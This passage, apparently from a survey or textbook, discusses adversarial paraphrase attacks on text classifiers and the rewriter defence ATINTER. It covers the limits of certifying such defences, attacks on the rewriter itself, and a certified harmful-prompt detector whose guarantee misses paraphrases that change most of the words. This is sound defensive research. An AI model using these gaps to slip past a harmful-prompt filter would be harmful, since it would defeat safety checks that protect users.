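These test scores are not a certificate. To guarantee that f(T(x′)) = f(T(x)) for every paraphrase, a developer could prove that T maps every paraphrase to the same text. That requires a description of all the paraphrases, which is the original problem, and a proof about T, which is harder to analyse than the classifier. The version of ATINTER in the table has 220 million parameters, twice as many as BERT, and it outputs a sentence instead of a label. A table that replaces each word with one representative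 of its group is simple enough to prove things about, but it relies on the groups in which Jia and colleagues found both "good" and "terrible".

A rewriter can also erase a real difference in meaning. If T turns "The film is not good" into "The film is good", no classifier can recover the right label. ATINTER's training may encourage such errors, because TextFooler sometimes reverses the meaning, as in the earlier change from "compelling" to "unconvincing". A rewriter trained to undo that change learns to turn "unconvincing" into "compelling", even though a critic might have meant "unconvincing". The small loss on unaltered reviews suggests such errors are rare in ordinary text, but Gupta and colleagues did not test reviews edited to reverse their meaning.

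They acknowledge that an attacker could target the rewriter itself, but they did not try this. They expect it to be difficult because the attacker cannot see the rewriter's internal scores and small edits to its input are hard to turn into small edits to its output.

*Towards the Worst-case Robustness of Large Language Models* (2025) places a rewriter in front of a detector of harmful prompts and certifies the combination by randomized smoothing, with a million random samples per prompt. The full set of tests, with 50 prompts for each setting, took about two weeks on eight data-centre graphics processors. The certificates cover only a limited number of substituted word pieces or a suffix added to the prompt, so they don't cover a paraphrase that changes most of the words.
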